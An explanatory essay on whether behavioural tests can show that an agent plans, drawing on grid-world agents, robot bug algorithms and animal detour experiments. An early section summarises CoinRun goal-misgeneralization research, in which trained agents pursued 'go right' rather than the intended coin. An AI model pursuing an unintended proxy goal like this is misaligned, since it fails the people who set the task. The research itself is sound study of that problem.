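# Telling planning agents from reactive ones: why watching behaviour is not enough, and which tests help

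## Three agents that take the same path to a goal

A planning agent, such as a chess program that searches through possible lines of play, chooses its actions by predicting where they lead and comparing the results, usually several steps ahead. A reactive system, such as a thermostat, acts on its present input, perhaps with a little memory, and makes no such comparison. An observer usually sees only the actions, not the process that produces them. A rat crossing a maze, or a neural network steering a character through a video game, can make the same series of moves by fixed habit as by careful search.

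Psychologists studying animals faced this problem long before computer scientists did with machines. Both have tried to solve it by changing something in the surroundings and watching how the animal or machine responds. The problem also has practical importance for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that people who work on alignment want to notice goals that a system has acquired without anyone specifying them.

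### The demonstration

Grace Kind, an independent writer and researcher, reduced the problem to three agents on a web page, *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024). Each agent is a small function that, at every moment, receives the agent's position and the position of some food, and returns up, down, left or right. Visitors press a button, watch the agents move, and try to guess the three functions. Watching doesn't help them, because all three agents take the same path to the food.

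Kind gives the one-line code for agent A and describes the other two in words. B "naively moves towards the food", while C can plan ahead. The rules for B and C below are the simplest reconstructions that fit her descriptions.

```
A:  return right

B:  if food.x > self.x: return right
    if food.x < self.x: return left
    if food.y > self.y: return up
    return down

C:  count[food] = 0
    spread outwards from the food, giving each open square
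        1 + the lowest count among its neighbours
    return the move to the neighbour with the lowest count
        (if several tie: right, then left, then up, then down)
```

C's counts are the number of steps from each square to the food, so an agent that always moves to a lower count follows a shortest path. To compute the counts, C needs a list of the walls, which A and B never use. C therefore differs from B both in having a map and in searching it.

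An agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid, where x runs from 0 to 6 left to right and y runs from 0 to 6 bottom to top. It starts at (1,3), and the food is at (5,3), four squares to the right. If it tries to move into a wall or off the edge, it stays where it is. The run ends when it reaches the food.

In the open grid, A goes right four times and reaches the food. B also goes right four times, because at each square it finds that the food's x is larger than its own. C computes a count of 4 for its starting square, 3 for the square to the right, and so on down to 0. It too goes right four times, since that is the only shortest path.

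When the food is instead at (1,5), two squares above the start, A goes right as before, reaches the edge at (6,3) after five moves and stays there. B and C both go up twice and eat.

With the food back at (5,3) and a wall on (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4), all three agents first step right to (2,3), so the first move still doesn't distinguish them. A then pushes against the wall for ever. B does too, because the food is still to its right on the same row. C has a count of 7 at (2,3) and 6 at the square above, so it goes up to (2,5), along the top of the wall, and down to the food, taking 8 steps in total.

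| Situation | A | B | C | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food at (5,3), no walls | arrives in 4 steps | arrives in 4 steps | arrives in 4 steps | none |
| Food moved to (1,5) | ends at (6,3) | arrives in 2 steps | arrives in 2 steps | A from B, A from C |
| Food at (5,3), walls on (3,2), (3,3), (3,4) | stops at (2,3) | stops at (2,3) | arrives in 8 steps | A from C, B from C |
| Food at (1,5), wall on (1,4) | ends at (6,3) | stays at (1,3) | arrives in 4 steps | all three pairs |

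Neither moving the food nor adding walls is enough on its own to separate all three agents, whichever squares are chosen. With the food on the starting row and to the right, B's rule returns "right" on every square it can reach before the food, so A and B make the same moves under any arrangement of walls. Without walls, B and C return the same move wherever the food lies. Separating all three takes both changes, either in two runs or combined as in the last row of the table. In the combined run, only C eats and A and B get stuck in different places, so an observer who recorded only whether each agent ate could not tell A from B.

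If C broke ties by going up before going right, it would reach food at (4,5) by a different route from B's, in the same number of steps. The difference would come from the order in which C's code lists the directions, so it would not be a sign of planning.

### What one run fixes

A policy is any rule that gives a system's action for each situation or history it may meet. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions. The open-grid run is a trajectory of four situations, with the agent on a different square in each and the food at (5,3). The policy covers far more situations, since the open grid alone has 2,352, with 49 possible squares for the agent and 48 for the food. A rule could return any of four moves in each of the 2,348 situations that were not observed, so the number of rules that agree with the run is 4 to the power of 2,348, which has 1,414 digits. Nearly all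 of these rules are nonsense, but the recorded steps do not exclude them. An observer excludes them by assuming that sensible rules are more likely.

Two systems are observationally equivalent when they have behaved the same way in every situation observed so far. If they start on the same square and choose the same move on each square they reach, they follow the same path. That path doesn't show what either would have done on other squares.

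A trained neural network has shown the same ambiguity, even though nobody wrote a line that returned "right". In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in the level, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

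A later set of experiments, *CoinRun* (2023), gives the reason formally. Let R be the reward for getting the coin, R′ the reward for going to the right, and E the set of levels with the coin at the right end. The two rewards are equal on E, so the corresponding policies are also equal there: π^R|_E = π^R′|_E. Because training rewards only behaviour on E, it doesn't favour one policy over the other.

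The amount of training data did not help. *CoinRun* used 100,000 generated levels, which varied in terrain and hazards but never in the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level.

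Scores are a poor guide to an agent's goal in this game too. *CoinRun* also ran a baseline that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, which the paper plausibly attributes to skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An experimenter who saw only that the trained agent got the coin in more than half of the levels might well have concluded that the coin was its goal.

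Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making the mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the network resembles A, whose function takes no food position as input. Unlike A, though, it jumps over obstacles, which requires some sensitivity to what is in front of it.

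### Pursuing a goal and planning for it

Moving the food tests whether the agent's actions depend on where the food is, and building the wall tests whether the agent can reach the food when the direct path is blocked. B passes the first test but fails the second, so it pursues a goal without planning, which makes it the most instructive of the three agents.

A system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about a particular outcome across varied circumstances. This definition doesn't require any particular method, and B meets it wherever the food is placed, as long as nothing stands in between. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how psychologists have tested rats in the same way, by moving the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal and isn't just following a habit.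 B would pass such a test at once, so passing is not by itself evidence of planning.

It is hard to say exactly which goal B pursues, because its code sends it to whatever position it receives under the name of food, even if a stone is there. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse walking through a maze to some cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. All three goals predict the same walk until somebody thinks of a change for which the predictions differ, and it is always possible to draw a finer distinction. They also describe a maze with no cheese, where no walk is better than any other for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. The examples don't require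 so strong a conclusion, since A is indifferent to the food under any reasonable description of the food. But they are right that "it has a goal" is incomplete until somebody says which goal and over which range of changes.

Planning also requires a world model, which is information inside a system from which the results of its possible actions can be predicted. C's world model consists of its map of the walls and the assumption that a move shifts it by one open square. C can use these to predict what would happen on paths it never takes. B's code contains no prediction, although its author evidently knew that going right increases x and wrote the rule accordingly.

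*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) separates reactive from planning systems in nearly the same way, by asking whether a system acts on a model that includes the consequences of its own actions. Its reactive systems include thermostats and agents that pick the highest-valued action from a stored table. It divides planning systems into two grades. Those in the lower grade, which it calls "sentient" in a technical sense, choose actions by the sensory consequences they expect, without aiming at a particular end state. Those in the higher grade, "intentional", work backwards from a chosen end state to the present, much as C's counts spread outwards from the food. So a system can also plan without having an end state as its goal, the reverse of B's case.

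B is closer to being a planner than its code suggests. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on AI, sorts agents by how far they look ahead. One class does not consider the future at all, while a "greedy" agent, which looks one step ahead, counts as the simplest planner with a fixed horizon. B could be rewritten as a greedy agent. It would work out which square each of the four moves would lead to if there were no walls, count the steps from each square to the food as if the grid were open, and take the move with the smallest count, breaking ties in C's order. This version predicts and compares, though only barely, and it returns the same move as the original B for every position of agent and food. Whether B is a reactive system or a very short-sighted planner therefore depends on how its code is written.

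A system that looks further ahead can also fail at the wall. Suppose a planner can search four steps ahead and heads for the reachable square nearest the food, staying put if none is nearer than its own. Like the greedy B, it counts the steps to the food as if there were no walls. At (2,3), in front of the wall, it is three steps from the food by that count, and no square it can reach in four steps is nearer. The first nearer square, (4,4), is five steps away, so the planner stops where A and B stop. *When to Plan* (2026) reports the same problem in a box-pushing task, where shallow searches did badly in most situations because they could not find the long sequences of moves that the goal required. A system that fails at a wall may have planned too few steps ahead, or it may not have planned at all.

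The agent in that paper is also hard to label as a whole as either planning or reactive. It learns to choose from moment to moment whether to act from a reactive policy or use computation to search, and in three of five tasks it ended up dividing its choices almost equally between the two. For such a system, it makes more sense to ask whether it planned a given step.

Kind distinguishes her agents by how much agency they have. She gives C much more than B, because C can plan, and she doubts that A is an agent at all. Other authors define agency by the pursuit of goals, or by whether treating something as an agent helps to predict it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, applies "agent" to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a pocket calculator, but describes the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide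 the world into agents and non-agents. In that usage A is an agent too, though it performs badly once the food has moved. Nobody disputes that B follows the food and stops at the wall, but agency is a contested property that comes in degrees, and an argument over whether B has it can easily be an argument about the word.

### Three limits on what behaviour can show

A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to the environment, the goal or the reward to see how behaviour responds. It becomes a behavioural test when rival accounts of the system predict different responses to it. Moving the food tests A against B but not B against C, because B and C predict the same response. Three claims about the limits of such evidence are easy to confuse, though they differ considerably in strength.

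The weakest claim is that passive observation is not enough. Repeating the open-grid run a thousand times would add nothing to the first run. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. Undisturbed, the beetle seems to know what it is doing. If somebody takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Watching can sometimes settle the question, because food sometimes moves without an experimenter's help and a patient observer may be lucky. But the variation that happens to occur may not be the variation that matters, as the 100,000 levels of CoinRun show.

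A limited set of perturbations is also not enough. Kind's two changes sort her agents perfectly because the observer already knows that there are three candidates and roughly what they are. If the list of candidates is open, a finite set of tests can't distinguish between rules that agree on all of those tests. Some rules get round walls without planning, for example by following the wall's edge. Langosco and colleagues had the same difficulty. Moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin", but it didn't distinguish "go right" from "go to a tall wall that faces left", because such a wall also stood at the end of the levels. They had to run more experiments to favour "go right".

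*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design environments. The agent must pursue its goal optimally in every environment, including new ones. According to the paper, agents built on language models probably do not meet these conditions. B does not meet them either, because it stops pursuing the food effectively when it faces the wall. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would infer that B had no interest in food, or that its goal was to stand next to walls.

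The strongest claim is that even complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough to show whether a system plans. This claim rests on the distinction *Intelligent Agents* draws between an agent function and an agent program. The agent function is the full table of what an agent does after every possible history of inputs, which an experimenter could in principle fill in by trying them all. The agent program runs inside the agent and produces those actions. Many programs can compute the same function, and one that only looked up a planner's stored answers would produce the same actions without planning. For example, an experimenter who tested the two versions of B on every square, with every arrangement of food and walls, would get two identical tables.

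Kind tells her visitors that it is often difficult to identify which agent has the most agency without either knowing the agents' internal logic or adding something to the environment. Either method works for her three agents, but somebody has to read the code to distinguish the two versions of B, because adding things to the environment never helps.

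## Getting round a wall without planning

A reactive agent can get past the wall, so getting past it doesn't show that an agent plans. Of Kind's three agents, only C, the planner, gets past it. But a fourth agent, D, which has no map and never searches, reaches the food in as few steps as C with the original three-cell wall.

```
D:  head for the food as B does
    when a wall blocks the move:
        hit = distance to the food
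        turn left and follow the wall, keeping it on the right
        leave the wall on the starting row, once the food is
            nearer than hit and the next square towards it is open
```

D has to remember its starting row, the distance at which it hit the wall, the direction it is facing and whether it is following a wall. It never works out where a move would lead.

### Eight steps, then twelve

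With the food at (5,3) and walls on (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4), D steps from (1,3) to (2,3) and hits the wall. It turns left and goes up to (2,4) and (2,5), where the wall on its right ends. It follows the wall round through (3,5), (4,5) and (4,4) to (4,3). There it is back on its starting row, one step from the food, so it moves to the food and eats. D takes 8 steps, the same as C.

C and D make the same first five moves, but at (4,5) D goes down and C goes right. C goes right only because of its tie-breaking order. If it broke ties in favour of squares touching a wall, it would make the same eight moves as D.

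Adding a wall cell at (2,5) makes C and D take different routes. D goes up to (2,4) as before, into a corner with walls above and to the right. It backs out through (1,4), climbs to (1,5) and (1,6), goes above the new cell through (2,6) and (3,6), drops to (3,5), and reaches the food through (4,5), (4,4) and (4,3) after 12 steps. C still takes 8 steps. From (2,3) it goes down to (2,2) and (2,1), along the bottom to (5,1), and up to the food. The new cell raises the count on (2,4), so C turns away at (2,3) without entering the corner.

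This result calls for caution because a mirror image of D, which keeps the wall on its left, also goes down at (2,3) and arrives in 8 steps. The added cell penalises only one direction of turning.

### What wall-following can guarantee

Keeping a hand on one wall solves every maze without loops. In such a maze all the walls join up, so the walker traces a single outline, goes into each dead end and comes out again. The walker uses each corridor at most once in each direction, so in a maze of N squares it finds the exit within 2(N − 1) steps. Testing an agent on such mazes, however many, would therefore not show whether it plans.

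The guarantee no longer holds when a wall stands on its own. Without its rule for leaving the wall, D would circle the three-cell wall forever, on a loop of 12 squares that passes next to the food. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) describes a partial remedy called the Pledge algorithm. The walker picks a fixed heading, keeps a running total of its turns while it follows a wall, and leaves when the total returns to zero. This gets it out of mazes with detached walls, but it may walk past a goal in the open.

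D's own rule is a grid version of Bug2, an algorithm from Lumelsky and Stepanov's *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles* (1987). They asked how little a robot needs to know to be certain of reaching a target. Their robot is a point on a flat plane. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, has a few words of computer memory, and detects obstacles only by touch. The obstacles can have any shape, as long as each has a closed boundary of finite length, no two touch, and only finitely many lie within any given distance. Under these assumptions, the robot either reaches the target or establishes in finite time that it can't be reached.

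Their more cautious algorithm, Bug1, walks all the way round each obstacle it meets, remembers the point nearest the target, returns to that point by the shorter way and sets off again. If d is the straight-line distance from start to target and pᵢ is the perimeter of obstacle i, the path is never longer than

d + 1.5 Σ pᵢ

The straight stretches add up to at most d, because the agent always leaves an obstacle at a point nearer the target than where it reached it. Each obstacle adds one full circuit, plus at most half a circuit to get back to the leaving point. On the grid with the three-cell wall, a Bug1 agent would need 20 steps: 1 to the wall, 12 round it, 6 back to (4,3) and 1 to the food.

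Bug2 leaves the obstacle sooner, when it meets the straight line from start to target at a point nearer the target. LaValle (2020), in *The Bug2 strategy*, gives its bound as

d + ½ Σ nᵢ pᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of times obstacle i crosses that line. A convex obstacle, one without dents, crosses it twice, so it costs at most one perimeter. A maze-like obstacle can cross it many times, and the robot may then walk the same stretch repeatedly. McGuire and colleagues give d + Σ pᵢ as Bug2's maximum without qualification, but Lumelsky and Stepanov prove that figure only for scenes in which neither the start nor the target lies inside a dent of an obstacle.

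They also proved that for any method without complete information about the obstacles, including a planner, there is a scene where the path is at least d + Σ pᵢ, minus an arbitrarily small amount. The proof starts the robot at the closed end of a long corridor that opens away from the target. The robot has to walk out and come back, and the proof then keeps only the walls it touched. Each stretch of wall has two faces, so the perimeter is as long as the walk out and back. A planner that discovers walls by touch therefore can't guarantee a shorter worst-case path than Bug2 does among convex obstacles. If an agent can't see the wall in advance, a long detour is poor evidence that it doesn't plan.

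Lumelsky and Stepanov call all this path planning, and describe their robot as continuously planning its path. Lecture slides by Shehu, a computer scientist at George Mason University, place the same algorithms under the "reactive paradigm" because they have no global model of the world. Bug2 is reactive by the definitions used here, because it never compares alternatives. Bug1 does a very small amount of planning when it compares the two ways back to its leaving point, using lengths it has just measured, even though it looks much clumsier than Bug2 on the grid.

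Whether an agent gets round a wall can depend on its rule for leaving the wall. Lumelsky and Stepanov's simplest procedure, which McGuire and colleagues call Com, for "common sense", follows a wall only until the way towards the target is free. On the original three-cell wall, a Com agent leaves the wall at (2,5), goes right to (5,5) and then down to the food, which is exactly the path the planner, C, takes. With the extra wall cell at (2,5), the Com agent backs out of the corner to (1,4), finds the square to its right free, and steps back in. It then moves between (1,4) and (2,4) for ever.

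These guarantees also assume that the robot can track its position exactly. When McGuire and colleagues gave simulated robots noisy sensors, performance dropped sharply, especially when the robots' position estimates drifted. D would have the same trouble if it lost track of its starting row.

### Steering through clutter

Wall-followers look mechanical because they bump into things, whereas people crossing a crowded room turn before they touch anything, and their smooth routes look planned. Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003) asked in *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection* whether such routes could arise without an internal model of the scene or path planning.

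They had people walk through virtual scenes in a headset, and measured how quickly the walkers turned towards a goal or away from an obstacle. From this they built an equation for the walker's heading φ, the direction of travel, at constant speed:

```
φ'' = − b φ'
      − k_g (φ − ψ_g) (e^(−c1·d_g) + c2)
      + Σ_i  k_o (φ − ψ_i) e^(−c3·|φ − ψ_i|) e^(−c4·d_i)
```

φ' is the rate of turning and φ'' is its acceleration. The goal lies in direction ψ_g at distance d_g, and obstacle i lies in direction ψ_i at distance d_i. The first term damps turning. The second turns the heading towards the goal, and is stronger when the heading is further off and when the goal is nearer. The last turns the heading away from each obstacle, with an effect that fades with distance and is weak when the obstacle is well off to one side. With the constants fitted to the human data, only obstacles within about 30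 degrees of the heading and less than 4 metres ahead have much effect.

The model's paths very closely matched those of people avoiding a single obstacle. Fajen and colleagues then ran many scenes with ten obstacles placed at random between the agent and a goal 9 metres away. The agent always reached the goal without a collision, generally by an efficient route.

With two obstacles, the behaviour looks even more like a decision. One obstacle stood almost straight ahead at 4 metres. The other was slightly further away, and the researchers changed its position between runs. When it was half a degree off the heading, the agent passed to the left of both. At 5 degrees it passed to the right of both, and at 15 degrees it went between them. The heading settled in a different place each time because the relative strength of the pushes from the two obstacles changed. The agent did not compare the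 three routes, though an observer might well conclude that it had.

The equation also suggests a test that doesn't need a wall, which is to see whether the agent changes its route when its speed changes. In one simulated scene, the agent passed to the left of an obstacle at 0.25 metres per second and to the right at 1 metre per second, because at the higher speed it had less time to turn before the obstacle's push took effect. A planner looking for the shortest route would have no reason to change sides, although one that took its own turning circle into account might.

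The model can fail when obstacles are placed symmetrically about the agent's path. Suppose the agent approaches the three-cell wall head-on, with each cell as one obstacle. The goal and the middle cell lie straight ahead, so both their terms are zero. The pushes from the upper and lower cells are equal and opposite, so the heading doesn't change and the agent walks into the wall. A small nudge would break the balance, but the agent might then head for a "gap" between two cells of the solid wall, because the model treats obstacles as points without width. Fajen and colleagues report both kinds of failure with symmetrical obstacles, and expect mazes to require more knowledge of the surroundings than the model uses.

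A robot using a potential field, an older technique in robotics, can get stuck in another way. The technique adds an attractive force from the goal to repulsive forces from the obstacles and moves the robot in the direction of the sum. The robot can stop where the forces cancel, or oscillate in a hollow between obstacles. The steering model mostly avoids this in simple scenes because its agent never stops moving.

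### What a stricter obstacle test needs

A better test has to put the agent where a reactive rule and a planner would act differently. We then have to look for other reactive rules that might do the same as the planner. We can work this out on the grid one requirement at a time, using a fifth agent, E, which has no memory and can see two squares ahead. If there is a wall within two squares in the direction B would take, E goes up. Otherwise, it does what B does.

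The table gives the number of steps to the food when more cells are added to the original three. D treats the edge of the grid as a wall.

| Added wall cells | D | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (2,5) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| (2,5), (2,1) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| (2,5), (2,1), (2,6) | 22 | stuck at (1,6) | 10 |
| (2,1), (2,6) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

**The first move should lead away from the goal, before any contact.** With cells at both (2,5) and (2,1), the squares in front of the wall form a pocket. C first moves up to (1,4), further from the food, although it has touched nothing. D and its mirror image both walk into the pocket and need 12 steps. This test excludes any rule that learns about walls only by bumping into them, including Bug1 and Bug2. But E passes, following exactly the same path as C.

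McGuire and colleagues describe TangentBug, a bug algorithm with a range sensor, which can also turn away in time. For each visible edge of the obstacle, it adds the distance to that edge and the distance from there to the target, then heads for the edge with the smaller sum. Because it compares predicted path lengths, TangentBug is better described as a very short-sighted planner than as a reactive rule. A pass on this test alone can't distinguish it from E.

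**Some routes should be dead ends that the agent can see from the start.** Adding a wall cell at (2,6) closes the way over the top. E climbs to (1,6) and stays there, while C goes down on its first move. The whole layout has to be in view, because C would have no reason to go down if it couldn't see the closed end. A rule that looks along the wall both ways and heads for the nearest open end would still pass. Dead ends further along would catch that rule, but not a rule that fills in dead ends. In a maze of narrow corridors, such a rule marks every square with a single exit as closed, apart from the start and the food, and repeats this until no such square is left. In a maze without loops, only the correct route remains. The rule needs a complete map, but it never predicts the result of a move.

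**A wrong turn should end the run.** D reaches the food in the closed-top layout after 22 steps, and an experimenter who recorded only success would count that as a pass. If the pocket in front of the wall were a trap with no way out, D would be stuck after its first step. Traps rule out every method that relies on trying a route and backing out, including the guaranteed ones, because their guarantees assume that the robot can always go back along the wall. E would still pass wherever going up is the right choice. A random choice between two ways succeeds half the time, so one layout proves little. Over ten independent two-way layouts, an agent choosing at random gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts. The open side has to vary unpredictably, or an agent could pass with a fixed preference for one side.

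**A new shortcut should open after the agent has learned the long way.** Suppose an agent has practised in the layout with the closed top and has stored the ten moves that lead round the bottom. The experimenter then removes the cell at (2,5), which produces the layout in the table's last row. An agent that replays its moves still takes 10 steps, while C takes 8. Taking 8 steps therefore rules out a memorised route, but it doesn't rule out D or E, which also take 8 because they store no route and respond to the walls as they find them. A shortcut through the middle of the wall would be an even weaker test, since even B would walk straight through it. The agent must also be able to see the opening before it sets out, or a planner with an out-of-date map will go the long way too.

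**The agent should not have practised on the layout.** Otherwise it may have stored which move worked on each square. A new layout rules that out, but the agent could still be following a general rule that it learned from similar layouts or that somebody built into it. E has never practised anything, yet it gets through four of the five layouts because its author chose a rule that suits them. The experimenter therefore needs to know what the agent has experienced and to choose layouts where the regularities in that experience don't hold.

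None of these requirements is enough alone, since E meets several of them. Together they exclude all the simple rules in this section, but not every more elaborate one.

### When a planner fails

An obstacle test can also fail to detect an agent that plans. Suppose C's search works perfectly but its list of walls is empty, perhaps because its sensor doesn't register them. C computes the counts for an open grid, steps to (2,3), and pushes against the wall for ever. It behaves like B in every layout, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it can't plan.

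C would do better if it could add a wall to its map whenever it bumped into one. At (2,3) it would discover that (3,3) is blocked, search again and go up. At (2,4) it would try to go right, discover that (3,4) is blocked, search again and continue over the top. Apart from the two failed pushes, this is the same path that C took originally and that the Com agent takes without a map or a search. A planner that discovers walls by touch can therefore take the same path as an agent that follows walls by a rule.

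So before concluding from a failure that the agent doesn't plan, the experimenter has to show separately that it perceives the wall. One way is to place the same kind of wall across one of two equally short and otherwise equally attractive routes, choosing the side at random each time. An agent that reliably takes the open route without first touching the wall must have perceived it. E would pass this check whenever the wall came within its two squares and the way round was up, but that isn't a problem because the check is for perception, not planning.

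## Animals at a barrier

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used a barrier to separate minds from mechanisms. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never pass round its sides. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. With the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

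James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind. This criterion groups B with the filings and D, the wall-follower, with Romeo, although D doesn't plan. In a similar example of James's, a frog in water under an upturned jar swims down and escapes beneath the rim, whereas an air bubble stays at the top. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs often escaped this way after he had removed their cerebral hemispheres. Yet James argues in his next chapter that an animal without hemispheres can't deliberate or compare. If he is right, a frog can get round a barrier without comparing anything.

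Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives a modern version of the criterion that does not refer to the mind. By this version, anything goal-directed shows persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Their example is a dung beetle that has taken a ball of dung and has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. The beetle keeps to its heading over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. It steers by the polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

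The beetle doesn't need to predict where its steps lead to do any of this. B has both features too, as long as the grid is open. Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. They reserve agency for systems that contain the source of their own guidance, so a bacterium swimming up a food gradient has some agency and the rock has hardly any. Neither goal-directedness nor agency, in their sense, requires planning. They argue that a beetle with a built-in map would be fragile, because any mismatch between the map and the ground could send it the wrong way. That is a good objection to a fixed map, but it doesn't apply to a planner that looks around and corrects its map.

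### Rats that skipped a route

In *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Honzik looked for more than persistence. Their maze had three routes to food, and the rats learned to prefer shorter routes to longer ones. The two shortest routes shared the last stretch before the food.

In training, the experimenters sometimes blocked the shortest route before the junction, and the rats turned back and took the middle route, their next preference. In the critical test, the block was on the stretch shared by the shortest and middle routes, so it closed both. A rat that ran down the shortest route, met the block and came back could follow its usual order and try the middle route, or it could take into account that the middle route led to the same block and go straight to the longest. Most of the rats took the longest route.

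This is better evidence than getting round a wall. A rat that had stored only how good each route was would have had no reason to lower its estimate of the middle route, where it had not yet failed. To skip that route for the right reason, the rat had to know where it led, which is a small part of a world model.

The rats may have skipped it for other reasons, though. The title of a 1937 paper by the psychologist Z. Y. Kuo, *Forced Movement or Insight?*, names one of them. A rat that turns back from a block reaches the choice point already moving in a particular way, and this movement might carry it towards one route without the rat working anything out. The tracks were also open at the sides, so a rat might have seen the block from the choice point and avoided any route with a visible obstruction. To exclude both explanations, an experimenter would have to hide the block and vary the direction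 from which the rats return.

A later and more famous rat experiment has held up poorly. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, blocked it, and offered them new paths leading in different directions. The largest group chose a path that pointed close to the food, and many lecturers have presented this as proof that rats can take shortcuts over ground they have never crossed. elduvelle (2026), the online name of an author of a recent meta-analysis, says that the result replicates poorly and that the most solid attempts found something completely different. The 1946 experiment used a different maze and tested a different claim from the 1930 one, so the 1930 result has to be judged separately.

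### Spiders that choose from a tower

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often reaches its prey by a long indirect route. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether it can pick the right route before setting out. They put a spider on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see two raised walkways. Each ended at a dish, and one dish, chosen at random, held a dead spider as a lure. To reach either walkway, the spider had to climb down, cross the base and go up a pole. After leaving the platform, it couldn't see the lure until it was far along the correct walkway.

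The researchers tested 624 spiders in six layouts, each with the lure at either end. They raised the spiders in the laboratory, tested each one only once, and wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests to remove scent trails. They counted the first pole a spider touched as its choice. Most of the spiders that chose a pole chose the correct one, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the six layouts. In the sixth, very few spiders chose any pole when the lure was in one of the two dishes. Many spiders in the other layouts also made no choice, and most of those wandered about the base and walked off.

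Some layouts required the spider to start by walking away from the lure, and others required it to walk past the wrong pole first. These layouts are evidence against a simpler account of how jumping spiders make detours. Hill, in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* (1979), found that spiders of another genus remembered where the prey was and headed for a visible part of a plant that might give access to it. If *Portia* chose only objects that brought it closer to the prey, it would not begin by walking away.

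Tarsitano and Jackson went further and suggested that the spiders use no simple decision rule, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found no link between the type of route and the proportion of spiders that chose a route at all. But a spider could follow the correct walkway with its eyes from the lure back to the pole, remember the pole, and go there. This simple rule works equally well for every type of route, so it would produce no such link.

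In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) put a gap in one of the two walkways. The spiders inspected both and chose the complete one. They could also have done this by following each walkway by eye, because a gap interrupts the line. Such a spider would be doing something close to what C does with its counts, which also spread outwards from the food. The spider would walk to the same pole whether it was planning, by using what it sees to predict where each walkway would take it and comparing the two, or following a rule, by letting its gaze settle on whichever pole the unbroken line leads to.

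Cross and Jackson extended the test to 15 species in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016). Water surrounded the apparatus, and since these spiders avoid getting wet, they had no shortcut. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), the researchers also removed the lures once the spider had left the tower. The spiders chose the correct walkway 251 times and the wrong one 15 times, and all 15 species favoured the correct one. Since the spiders couldn't see the prey while crossing the base, they must have relied on something they remembered from the tower, though remembering which pole to walk to would be enough.

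Two findings suggest that the spiders remember more than a pole. In the 1997 tests, spiders that had taken the wrong walkway were much more likely to give up than those that had taken the right one, even at points where neither group could see the lure. Almost half of those on the wrong walkway stopped at the top of the first pole, and Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how they recognised the mistake. The second finding comes from experiments, reviewed by Cross and colleagues, in which researchers changed the number of prey while the spider was on its way. Spiders that had seen one lure at the start and found two near the end, or the reverse, were less likely to finish the detour. A change from three to four made no detectable difference. These spiders were comparing what they found with what they had seen earlier. A planner needs this kind of memory, but the experiments don't show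 that the spiders used it to choose a route.

A further experiment tested whether the spiders take a detour only when they need one. For *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), Cross and Jackson built a long walkway and sometimes added a direct causeway across the water. With the causeway in place, 49 of 60 spiders went straight to it. Without it, 38 of 60 went to the long walkway and 22 went to the edge where the causeway would have begun. None of the 49 spiders shown pieces of leaf instead of prey chose the walkway.

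The causeway clearly affected the choice, but the spiders' judgement was far from perfect. If all 60 spiders had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur about once in twenty experiments. Only 12 of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway completed it. The researchers counted only spiders that had spent at least four minutes looking at the relevant parts of the scene and then approached their choice directly. These rules are reasonable for testing what the spiders can do, but the percentages don't show how often they do it.

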